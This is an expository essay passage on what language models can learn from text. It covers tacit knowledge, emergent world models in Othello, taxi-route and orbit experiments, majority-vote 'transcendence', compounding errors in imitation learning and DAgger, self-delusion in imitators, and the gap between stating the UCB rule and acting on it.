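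Harry Collins classifies tacit knowledge by the reason it remains unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because experts want to keep it secret or don't realise that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, as balancing on a bicycle does. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Cycling in traffic requires it, because what other road users expect differs from one city to the next.

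Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate relational tacit knowledge with one of Collins's older cases, the construction of a type of carbon dioxide laser. Many scientists built the laser from a circuit diagram, but it didn't work. The diagram correctly showed what to connect to what, but not how long the lead from the capacitor to the top electrode should be. The capacitor was about the size of a car battery, so they naturally put it on the bench, which made the lead long. A long lead has a high inductance, which slows the sudden pulse of current that such a laser needs. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. A visitor could copy this arrangement without ever having thought about inductance.

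Collins studied collective tacit knowledge among gravitational-wave physicists. He sent a few of them a paper that attacked the standard way of building their detectors and asked whether they would follow it up. Its author was a university physics professor, and one respondent remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." But they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had little record of achievement, and the paper and journal seemed to cite the same few people. They also thought it typical of attacks on relativity, which most physicists had long ago stopped taking seriously. Collins himself added that years of training had taught them where to direct their attention.

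Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking within small groups of experts, and that language models have no access to those conversations. That is probably true of much of this talk, but several of the reasons on the list leave traces in writing, including the author's record and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text. They object that a statistical filter would also reject every radical new idea, whereas physicists sometimes consider one when it comes from a colleague they respect. This is a good argument against only counting how often an idea appears, but a weaker one against a model that can also take into account who is proposing the idea and why.

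Collins thinks a person can understand a field's work without being able to do it. He calls the ability to do the work contributory expertise. Someone with interactional expertise can't do the work but has spent long enough among practitioners to talk about it fluently and, Collins argues, to make practical judgements as good as theirs. Managers of large scientific projects depend on interactional expertise, since none of them could do every specialist's job. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagreed with Collins for decades, holding that understanding a practice requires skill in it.

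If Collins is right, never having kneaded dough doesn't by itself prevent a language model from giving sound advice about bread. The more serious obstacle is that people acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners, and most of that talk never reaches a corpus. Even long immersion may not be enough. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, and he and Thorne say that he still lacks the general apprenticeship in physics that the physicists relied on to judge the fringe paper.

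### How unstated knowledge gets into text

The strongest reply is that tacit knowledge often gets written down later. Physicists' eventual explanation of the laser's short lead in terms of inductance is now in print, as is Collins's list of reasons for ignoring the fringe paper. Collins and Thorne accept that this happens with relational tacit knowledge, but add that new work keeps producing more of it. The written record is therefore least complete where a field is changing fastest. Collins and Thorne also infer, partly from an experiment with altered puzzles, that models improve only as human writing improves, which is a much broader claim than the laser case can support.

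A model may also be able to write down some of what these accounts leave out. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on mathematics tutoring for children in the first to fifth grades. They gave GPT-4o 320 short tutoring conversations, each ending with a child's mistake and two replies to it, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert teacher, and asked it to describe how the experts think. For comparison, they used a guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

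In the first experiment, GPT-4o responded to 122 new mistakes using different guides, and also scored the responses from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Compared with no guide, the guide drawn from the conversations raised the average score by 0.72 points, and the guide drawn from the interviews raised it by 0.47. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as the one from the interviews.

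In the second experiment, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics wrote the replies. Without a guide, they scored 0.84 points below the experts on usefulness and caring. The interview guide reduced the gap to 0.43 points. With the guide drawn from the conversations, the novices scored 0.09 points above the experts, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

The results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. In both experiments, the guide drawn from the conversations had a clear advantage over the interview guide in caring, but the differences in usefulness were not statistically significant. The conversation-based guide included an explicit step about acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60% of the replies written with its help began with something like "Good try". That advice is useful, but it is easy to put into words. When Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o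 general tips from a college's web page for tutors, its answers scored about as well overall, though lower on usefulness. Another weakness is that a model did the scoring. Eight experienced tutors broadly agreed with its overall rankings (a correlation of 0.71), but less so on usefulness (0.54).

The method also needed data that an ordinary corpus rarely contains. Earlier researchers had recruited experts to respond to the same mistakes that novices had already responded to, so the model could compare the two replies. With only one to three conversations, the resulting guides were unreliable, and a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, got no benefit from the full set. Tutoring by text message is also an unusually favourable case because everything the expert does is already in writing, unlike a baker's decision to give the dough another minute.

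Spangher and colleagues show how much of a shared standard can remain unstated even when the decisions are on record. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including votes on short stories, decisions on scientific papers and accepted changes to software. They trained two kinds of model to predict the judgements. One kind received only scores on criteria that language models had put into words, such as whether a proof contains unexplained jumps. The other was also trained on the texts themselves.

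The models with access to the text predicted better in every field. For citations of scientific papers, the model limited to the stated criteria achieved only 58% of the full model's improvement over guessing. When the two models disagreed about which of several papers people had cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. The unstated share also tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement, which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge, though they tested and rejected several other explanations, including poorly worded criteria and irrelevant clues in the texts. Their full model learned some of the unstated part from writing, but only because the writing came with a record of what people had chosen.

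## What a model can recover about the world from text alone

Text often contains indirect evidence of what its writers left out. A forum post might begin "I doubled the yeast, put the dough by the stove and forgot about it until evening. When I lifted the lid, it had". Those exact words may not appear in any earlier post, but a model would give "collapsed" a high probability if its calculations included something like an estimate of how far the dough had risen. People write about a world that behaves in regular ways, so a model that captures those regularities can predict their writing better than one that doesn't. This is the best argument against treating language models as mere collections of word statistics.

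The argument shows that a model of the world would help with prediction, but not that training produces one. A large stock of shortcuts, such as expecting "collapsed" after "forgot" and "dough", might lower the loss nearly as much. Different situations can also lead people to write the same sentence, and *Why We Need World Models for AGI* concludes that more text may not be enough to tell those situations apart. To find out what training does produce, researchers have often used small worlds, such as board games, that they can compare with a model's internals.

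### Why it pays to track the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The record of a game lists up to 60 squares, such as E3 or C5, but not the colours of the discs.

Suppose Othello players choose at random among the legal moves, and that after 20 moves there are 40 empty squares, 10 of them legal. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the empty squares has a loss of ln 40, or 3.69 nats. One that spreads it evenly over the 10 legal squares has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which is the lowest possible. Reducing the loss from 3.69 to 2.30 requires information about the colours of the discs. Memorised openings don't provide it, because almost every sequence of 20 moves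 is new, and the last few moves aren't enough, because a disc placed on the third move may have changed colour several times.

Earlier moves affect which moves are legal only through the current board and whose turn it is. A model can therefore replace the whole list of moves with 64 entries, each empty, black or white, and update them after every move. This works even for games that are not in the corpus.

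### The Othello experiments

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether a model learns this method in training. They gave a small model 20 million games of random legal moves and no information about the rules. After training, its most likely next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. They then trained a model without the quarter of all possible games that start with one particular opening move. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

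To look for a representation of the board inside the model, the researchers used a probe, a small separate network that predicts the state of each square from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. At the best layer, the probe was wrong on 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model.

A probe might read a board state from the model's activations that plays no part in its predictions. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, distinguishes a system that conforms to a rule from one with an internal structure that causes it to do so. Li and colleagues tested for such a structure by adjusting the activations until the probe read a different state for one square. They then let the model finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against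 that board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both missing legal moves and included illegal ones. The edits worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach, which is hard to explain if the model relied on remembered sequences.

Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activations, had failed on the Othello model, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that such probes work if they classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white. A researcher can therefore miss a structure by looking for the wrong description of it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), a re-test with about 24 million synthetic games, also supports the idea that models learn how the game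 works.

### Good directions from a bad map

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a model represents the board internally. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to show that nearly perfect predictions guarantee very little about the underlying model. They also prove that exactly right predictions in every possible state would guarantee that the underlying model is correct.

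The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". One model trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes through a map with altered street lengths, and a third on random wandering. All three almost always proposed a legal next turn, and the model trained on true shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

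Vafa and colleagues then checked whether each model accepted the same continuations after two different routes that had reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A model with a coherent map would score 1. The wandering model scored 0.50 and the other two 0.10 or less. The map that best fitted the wandering model's directions included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With a 10% chance of this at each step, the shortest-route model completed only 6% of its trips without an illegal turn.

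Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion about the wandering model by examining its activations. They could decode the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy at nearly every intersection, and could usually decode where each street led. They also changed the encoded position to a different intersection, one turn from the taxi's destination. The model then took the correct turn from the new position in 93% of 200 cases, and never did so without the edit.

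Beckmann and colleagues trace the bad directions to the model losing track of its current intersection. The test trips were typically 32 moves long, compared with 9 in training. On long trips, the signal for the current intersection weakened and other intersections interfered with it. When they kept reinforcing the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score for accepting the same continuations rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so the explanation may be incomplete.

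Their evidence doesn't rescue the other two models:

| Training routes | Same continuations from the same place (Vafa and colleagues) | Trips without an illegal turn, 10% detours (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections readable with 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

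The last column depends partly on the method, since a simpler read-out by Vafa and colleagues recovered over 90% of positions for all three models. But the wandering model scores best on every measure. Similarly, in Othello, the model that Li and colleagues had trained on random games passed the tests for a coherent board, while the one they had trained on championship games failed.

The random datasets were also much larger, which may be part of the reason. Quantity probably isn't the whole reason, because the model with altered street lengths was trained on about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model and did no better. Random play visits parts of a world that purposeful people avoid. Most writing is purposeful, so experiments with random data probably overestimate how much a model recovers from ordinary text.

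### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². Newton's law also applies to problems besides orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

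Researchers trained a model with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, reasoning that a model that already used Newton's law internally should need only a few examples. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so positions alone could not have revealed the force. But the training examples included two correct force values from each test system, so the model only had to work out the effect of distance.

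The model predicted the forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best fit its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law all five times.

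In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how the model received its numbers. The earlier experiment had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Before training, the tokens for two neighbouring intervals are no more related than any other two tokens, so the model has to learn from examples that the intervals are close together. It had learned this only roughly, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate.

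Liu and colleagues trained new models on the coordinates themselves and varied how many past positions each could use. When a model could use only the last two, they could read the force from its activations almost perfectly (an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When it could use 100, they could read the force less accurately (an R² of about 0.9), but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. This makes sense because Newton's law gives the next position from the last two, whereas a long stretch of orbit makes it easy to fit an ellipse and continue it.

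The ellipse models also predicted better, so training didn't favor gravity. This result weakens the claim that such models learn no real structure and supports the view that they learn whatever structure suits the prediction task. Liu and colleagues used a much simpler setting, in which every sun had the same mass. They also read out the forces without editing them, so they haven't shown that the model used those forces.

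### How a model can beat its sources

A model that recovers only its sources' answers can still be right more often than any one source. Suppose three writers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. A model that gives the majority answer is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such writers, it is right about 98% of the time.

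A model that samples in proportion to these writers' answers is right only 60% of the time, as they are. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that such a model can't beat its best source on average when all the sources answer the same questions equally often. A low temperature changes the result by making the model give the most common answer nearly every time, which amounts to a majority vote.

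Researchers trained three chess models on the moves and results of online games, without ever showing them the board. The models learned from games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature close to zero, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Most of the benefit of the low temperature came from a small number of positions. This fits the idea that a low temperature acts like a vote among the players, since a weak player often plays reasonable moves until one serious blunder that most others of the same strength would not make.

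Nearly every chess game is new after about 15 moves, so the model can't have simply counted which moves people played in the same position. It has to combine what people did in similar positions, which requires some representation of what makes positions similar. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing experts' errors isn't evidence that a model can find ideas beyond theirs.

The third model didn't exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players it was trained on made less varied errors, and in common positions the stronger players did choose from a narrower range of moves. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

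A majority can be more accurate than its members only if their errors vary. Suppose the three writers all learned from one book that is right about 60% of the questions, and they repeat its mistakes. They always agree, so their majority is right only 60% of the time. A low temperature can reduce accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. If 60 of 100 recipe writers repeat the same mistake about kneading time and 40 give the correct time, the model gives the correct time in 40% of answers under ordinary sampling, but almost never at a very low temperature.

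When errors are scattered, however, a model can recover the correct answer even if most of its sources get it wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each had a random 20% of the facts right. They trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by 100 of these experts. At temperature zero, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives and the right one was usually the most common. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed near 20%.

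Abreu and colleagues accept that real non-experts often have the same misconceptions, and describe another way a model can outperform its sources in that case. If people write mostly about what they know, the text on each topic comes mainly from those who are good at it. A model can then match the lawyers on law and the bakers on bread, which no single person could do. This fails for topics that attract more confident amateurs than experts. A model may also combine facts that no single source contained. For example, one writer might give a flour's protein content, and another might give the amount of water that flours with that much protein absorb.

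### What text carries well and badly

Models seem to be best at recovering relations between distinct things, such as which streets meet or which moves are legal, which tokens can express exactly. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* reports an experiment in which the written rules of a new game were enough to build a working simulator. Agents that trained with direct access to the state of the game won about 79% of their games, while language models that had only the text won 11% and often lost because they failed to keep track of the state. The rules weren't missing anything that would explain this difference, though the agents' practice explains part of it.

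Models trained on ordinary writing also show some evidence of relational structure. Budding describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. When they asked the model about walking there, its answer included passing the Brandenburg Gate, so the edit changed a fact connected to other facts, not just one sentence.

Language models are worse at recovering quantities. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without identifying these figures as forces. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training text, but most of their estimates for the other moments were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better. The difficulty may come partly from how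 models process numbers, since models trained on orbits did better with raw coordinates than with tokens.

Text-only models seem to have trouble with sensory qualities, but text preserves some of the relations between sensations. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT by Abdou and colleagues, which found that the activations for colour words correspond to a standard three-dimensional map of colours. A model might likewise learn from recipes that well-kneaded dough is smoother and more elastic than dough that needs more work, though not exactly how smooth it is.

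## Learning from records of action and learning by acting

Imitation learning is learning to act by copying recorded behaviour. For example, someone could learn to bake by pausing a film of an expert baker before each move and guessing what the baker will do. The film continues with what the baker did, however badly the learner guesses, but a learner who adds too much water at a real counter then has to work with wet dough.

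| | Learning from records | Learning by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses each action | The recorded expert | The learner |
| What the learner sees next | What followed the expert's choice | What follows its own choice |
| What training rewards | Matching the expert | A good result |

Next-token training is imitation learning, with each token as an action and the text before it as the situation. In training, the model predicts every word of a recipe from the author's earlier words, even where it would have written something else. When it writes a recipe itself, it continues from its own words. The same mismatch arises when developers fine-tune an agent on a stronger model's sessions. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on agents that operate websites, points out that such an agent trains on situations its teacher reached but has to act in the situations it reaches itself.

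### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how this mismatch can make mistakes compound. A small mistake can lead to a situation that the records don't contain. The learner has no example to copy there, so it is more likely to make other mistakes, and each one may take it further from anything the expert did.

Suppose a learner makes one error per 100 steps in the situations the expert met, and a task takes 50 steps. If errors only add up, the learner makes 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 mistakes per task on average. If they compound, Ross and Bagnell's limit is

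expected extra mistakes ≤ T²ε

where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate. Here that comes to 2,500 × 0.01 = 25 mistakes, or half of all steps.

A learner averages 25 mistakes in 50 steps only in the worst case. An average of one mistake per 100 steps on the expert's path could mean a 50% chance of a mistake at the first step and no mistakes later on that path. If a wrong first step also makes the other 49 steps wrong, the average is 25 mistakes. If the first mistake is equally likely at every step the learner reaches without one, and every step after it is wrong, the average is about 11. A learner that usually gets back on course will average close to 0.5. A developer can't tell from the records alone which of these will happen, because the records don't show what the learner does after a mistake.

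Language models do make more mistakes once they have made some. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

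That alone doesn't show compounding, since a constant accuracy of 95% per turn would give the same result. So Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation to contain more or fewer errors. The more wrong totals there were, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100, even though they were scored only on whether they had added the latest number correctly to the previous total. Larger models also showed this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely continuations, since a history full of errors is likely to continue with errors. If so, the effect is similar to how putting a trivia site's address before a question made correct answers more likely.

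However, models that reasoned at length before answering, which developers train them to do partly through reinforcement learning, were not affected by their earlier mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also found that models could maintain a written counter that only went up by one each turn, so the difficulty depends on how demanding each step is. But it cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover.

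### Corrections on the learner's own path

More records of the same kind may not help a learner that goes wrong in situations the expert never encounters. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation") in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner first trains on the expert's records. It then acts for itself, and the expert gives the right action for every situation the learner reaches. The learner retrains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats.

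They tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off a track floating in space. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar and included no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a Super Mario game, the learner that only copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them and the records contained no example of getting unstuck.

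A third test was closer to writing text. A program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at each letter to help with the next. When it was always given the correct previous letter in training, it got 83.6% of letters right, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The gain was probably small because the program still had the image of each letter, so a wrong guess had a limited effect on later ones.

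Corrections also lower the theoretical limit on mistakes from T²ε to uTε, where ε is the error rate on the learner's own path and u is the most steps that one mistake can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover from any mistake with a loss of three steps, the limit in the 50-step example would be 1.5 mistakes. If a mistake can ruin the whole task, u is 50 and the limit is 25 again.

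DAgger needs an expert that can be consulted throughout training. A stronger language model can fill that role, but the people who wrote a web corpus can't. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to programming. At each turn of a task, either a small student model or a larger teacher model acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The teacher also gave the action it would choose at every turn, and the student trained on those choices.

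On 466 real software problems, a student with 4 billion weights solved 27.3%, compared with 22.9% for one that had only copied the teacher's successful sessions. For students with 8 billion weights, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%. These gaps are about 20 and 30 problems, so chance may explain part of them. With a simpler version, in which the student began each task and the teacher finished it, the smaller student solved 24.5%. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) also had an expert model take over partway through programming tasks and concluded that agents need such data as well as the expert's own records.

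Li and colleagues also measured the drift by comparing the smaller student's token probabilities with the teacher's in situations the student had reached itself. As the student trained on the teacher's sessions, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, but with further training it rose again to 0.126. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This is good evidence that, at least in small models, a student trained only by copying still differs from its teacher in situations it reaches itself, although the divergence here was modest.

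A model can sometimes supply the correction itself. In *InT* (2026), a small model replaced one wrong step in a failed solution and continued from there, which made success 22 times as likely. The corrections were much weaker when the model had no reference solution, so the method still depended on someone having solved the problem.

### When copying is enough

Plain imitation does not always lead to quadratic growth. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, the loss used in next-token training. They counted the runs that contain a mistake, rather than the steps that do. In the 50-step example, at most half of the runs contain one. Such a run can go wrong at no more than 50 steps, so the average is again at most 25 per run.

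If the task lengthens to 100 steps and the learner still makes one error per 100 steps, the old limit rises fourfold, to 100 mistakes. Foster and colleagues prove that, for a given number of recorded runs, the limit on the share of runs with a mistake need not rise with the length of the runs. If that share stays at a half, the limit on mistakes only doubles, to 50. It still rises because one mistake can ruin the rest of a run.

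This result has three conditions. The learner must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. It must use the same weights at every step, as language models do, or at least share them heavily between steps. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. When all three hold, asking the expert for corrections can't improve the guarantee in general.

Human writing clearly fails the last condition, since 70 writers might choose "warm" and 30 "cool" in the same place. When the expert's choices vary, the number of recorded runs a learner needs can grow with the square of their length, and corrections don't remove this worst case. The learner needs fewer runs if no single choice affects the outcome much.

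Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, with runs of 50 to 500 steps. The imitators did about as well on long runs as on short ones. But small GPT-2 models that learned to close brackets in the right order by copying an expert model did worse as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's behaviour becoming harder to represent, and the expert's weights did become more complex with length.

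Corrections can also help for a reason mostly unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues describe an expert whose first move is very hard to copy but whose second move can make up for a bad first one. A learner that has only records must master the first move, but one that gets corrections can learn the second instead. In the same way, a novice baker might never shape a loaf as a master does but soon learn to reshape a bad one.

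The first condition is the most doubtful for language models, because no model represents human writing exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines what happens when this condition fails. In the worst case, no efficient change to the training method can do much to stop errors from growing with length. According to the paper, however, its measure of the mismatch between model and human writing may not be meaningful for pretraining, so it remains unclear how far the worst case applies to real language models.

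### Choosing a box and watching someone choose

A learner that predicts the expert perfectly can still go wrong if the expert knew something the records leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

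Each box has the prize half the time. When a model sees the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 in the numerator is the probability that the expert opens box 1 if the prize is there, and the 0 is the probability that the expert opens it if the prize is in box 2. The model's certainty is justified because the expert's choice depended on where the prize was.

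Now the model has to choose. It has no information about the prize, so it copies the expert's overall frequencies and picks a box at random. If it picks box 1, the correct probability is

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = P(prize in 1) = ½

The word "do" marks an action chosen independently of where the prize is. The action can affect what happens next, but it is not evidence of what was already in the box. A model that treats its own choice as if the expert had made it uses the first formula and predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

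More records would not help, because the opened box contains the prize in every one of them. The learner already predicts the expert perfectly, so this problem differs from compounding error, which shrinks as those predictions improve.

The mistake can make an imitator more confident in an action even after that action fails. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing, the probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to about 0.08, because a loss is three times as likely on a bad machine. But if the imitator treats its own choice as an expert's, the probability rises to 0.33, because an expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best. In three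 simulated runs of 20 rounds, an imitator that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine twice, while one that did not treat its choices as evidence found the best machine every time.

A recipe writer who says the dough is now smooth has usually felt it. A language model can write the same sentence without any dough, and the most likely next step in the text is still to shape the loaf. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the guess is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author, because a name there would normally come from someone who knew it.

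An experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows how much weight a model can give to a sentence in its own reasoning. While a model was choosing moves on a grid, researchers inserted a sentence claiming that a second look showed a different move to be correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given its intended move a probability below 0.7, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. Switching is not entirely unreasonable, since a real second look would be evidence, but the model acted as if a second look had taken place when none had.

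Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible when the rest of the context reveals the hidden fact. For example, an imitator that can see through the box's lid doesn't need to infer anything from its own choice. Otherwise, one remedy is to have an expert who knows the hidden fact say what to do as the learner acts, much as in DAgger. Another is to retrain the model on its own actions and their results. Douglas and colleagues prove that this removes the delusion in a simplified setting. In the box example, the imitator would be retrained on records of itself choosing at random and finding a frog half the time.

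Douglas and colleagues also describe a failure that doesn't depend on hidden facts. In a three-round card game, playing three diamonds always wins, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a diamond start wins only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winners began with a heart. A model that predicts what a winner would do starts with a diamond only a third of the time, because its first move reflects how badly the random players continued after a diamond, even though it would play the remaining rounds perfectly. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own games raises the share of diamond starts to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

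### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

An expert without private information has to search for the prize, and an imitator can use something in the record of that search. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) built artificial systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables affected others. The links changed in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effects and then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a network only to copy the expert's actions.

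In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in systems where the strongest influence on E was D or a path through D. The network still earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices were closer to the best ones than to those of simpler strategies, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value so far. It had therefore learned to use the results of its own experiments, even when they revealed a link absent from the training episodes.

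Another version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, including in combinations absent from training.

These results are consistent with the example with the boxes. The expert in that example had knowledge from outside the record, while the expert here starts without knowing the links, and everything it finds out is in the record. If the expert with the boxes had looked under both lids before choosing, an imitator could have learned to look as well.

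The network also had to be able to act when Lampinen and colleagues tested it, since watching the variables without changing them was not enough. The setting was favourable in other ways, because the systems were small, the expert was nearly perfect and the supply of records was unlimited.

Explanations made a large difference in harder tasks. In one, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and only one of these features determined the reward. The agents learned better when they also had to predict written explanations of each result. In another, the rewarded object was unusual in all three features, so the agents could not tell from the reward which one mattered. When different objects were later unusual in different features, the agents chose by shape or by texture, depending on which their training explanations had described.

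Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights and no post-training, on a written version of the object task. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the reward depended on one of two features, and in the test it depended on a third. Chinchilla could apply the strategy to the new feature only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The evidence is limited because there were only three prompts per condition and the researchers had selected the examples for good performance on the familiar features.

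The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that a system fitted only to observed data can't reason about actions and experiments. Lampinen and colleagues reply that the web is full of other people's experiments, from scientific articles to accounts of debugging, and that experimental results are still experimental when someone only reads about them. They still expect models that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies. Published accounts leave out many failed attempts, so a model that learns from them probably gets too few examples of what experimenters try next after repeated failures.

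## Stating a method and carrying it out

The web contains plenty of advice on how to experiment, and next-token training teaches models to reproduce it. Following the advice is a different task. Researchers have compared reproducing advice with following it in the same model, and many call the difference the "knowing-doing gap".

### Working out the best button and pressing another

Someone with 50 plays on a row of slot machines has to divide them between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. A standard rule, the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each machine a score and plays the one with the highest. In a common version,

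score = average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of plays on all the machines and n is the number on this one. The last term shrinks as a machine gets more plays and is infinite for a machine with none, so the rule tries every machine once before it repeats any.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, a version of this problem with coloured buttons and told it to write down the UCB rule, compute the scores and choose accordingly. In 64 games of 50 steps each, it worked out the right button 87% of the time but pressed that button only 21% of the time. Another 58% of the time, it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. The paper doesn't make clear whether these last two figures are shares of all steps or only of those with correct working. Either way, when its working was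 correct, the model acted on it at most about a quarter of the time.

In one example, the model had tried only the blue and green buttons. It gave green a score of about 1.47, gave the other buttons infinite scores and labelled them high priority. It then pressed green, on the grounds that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

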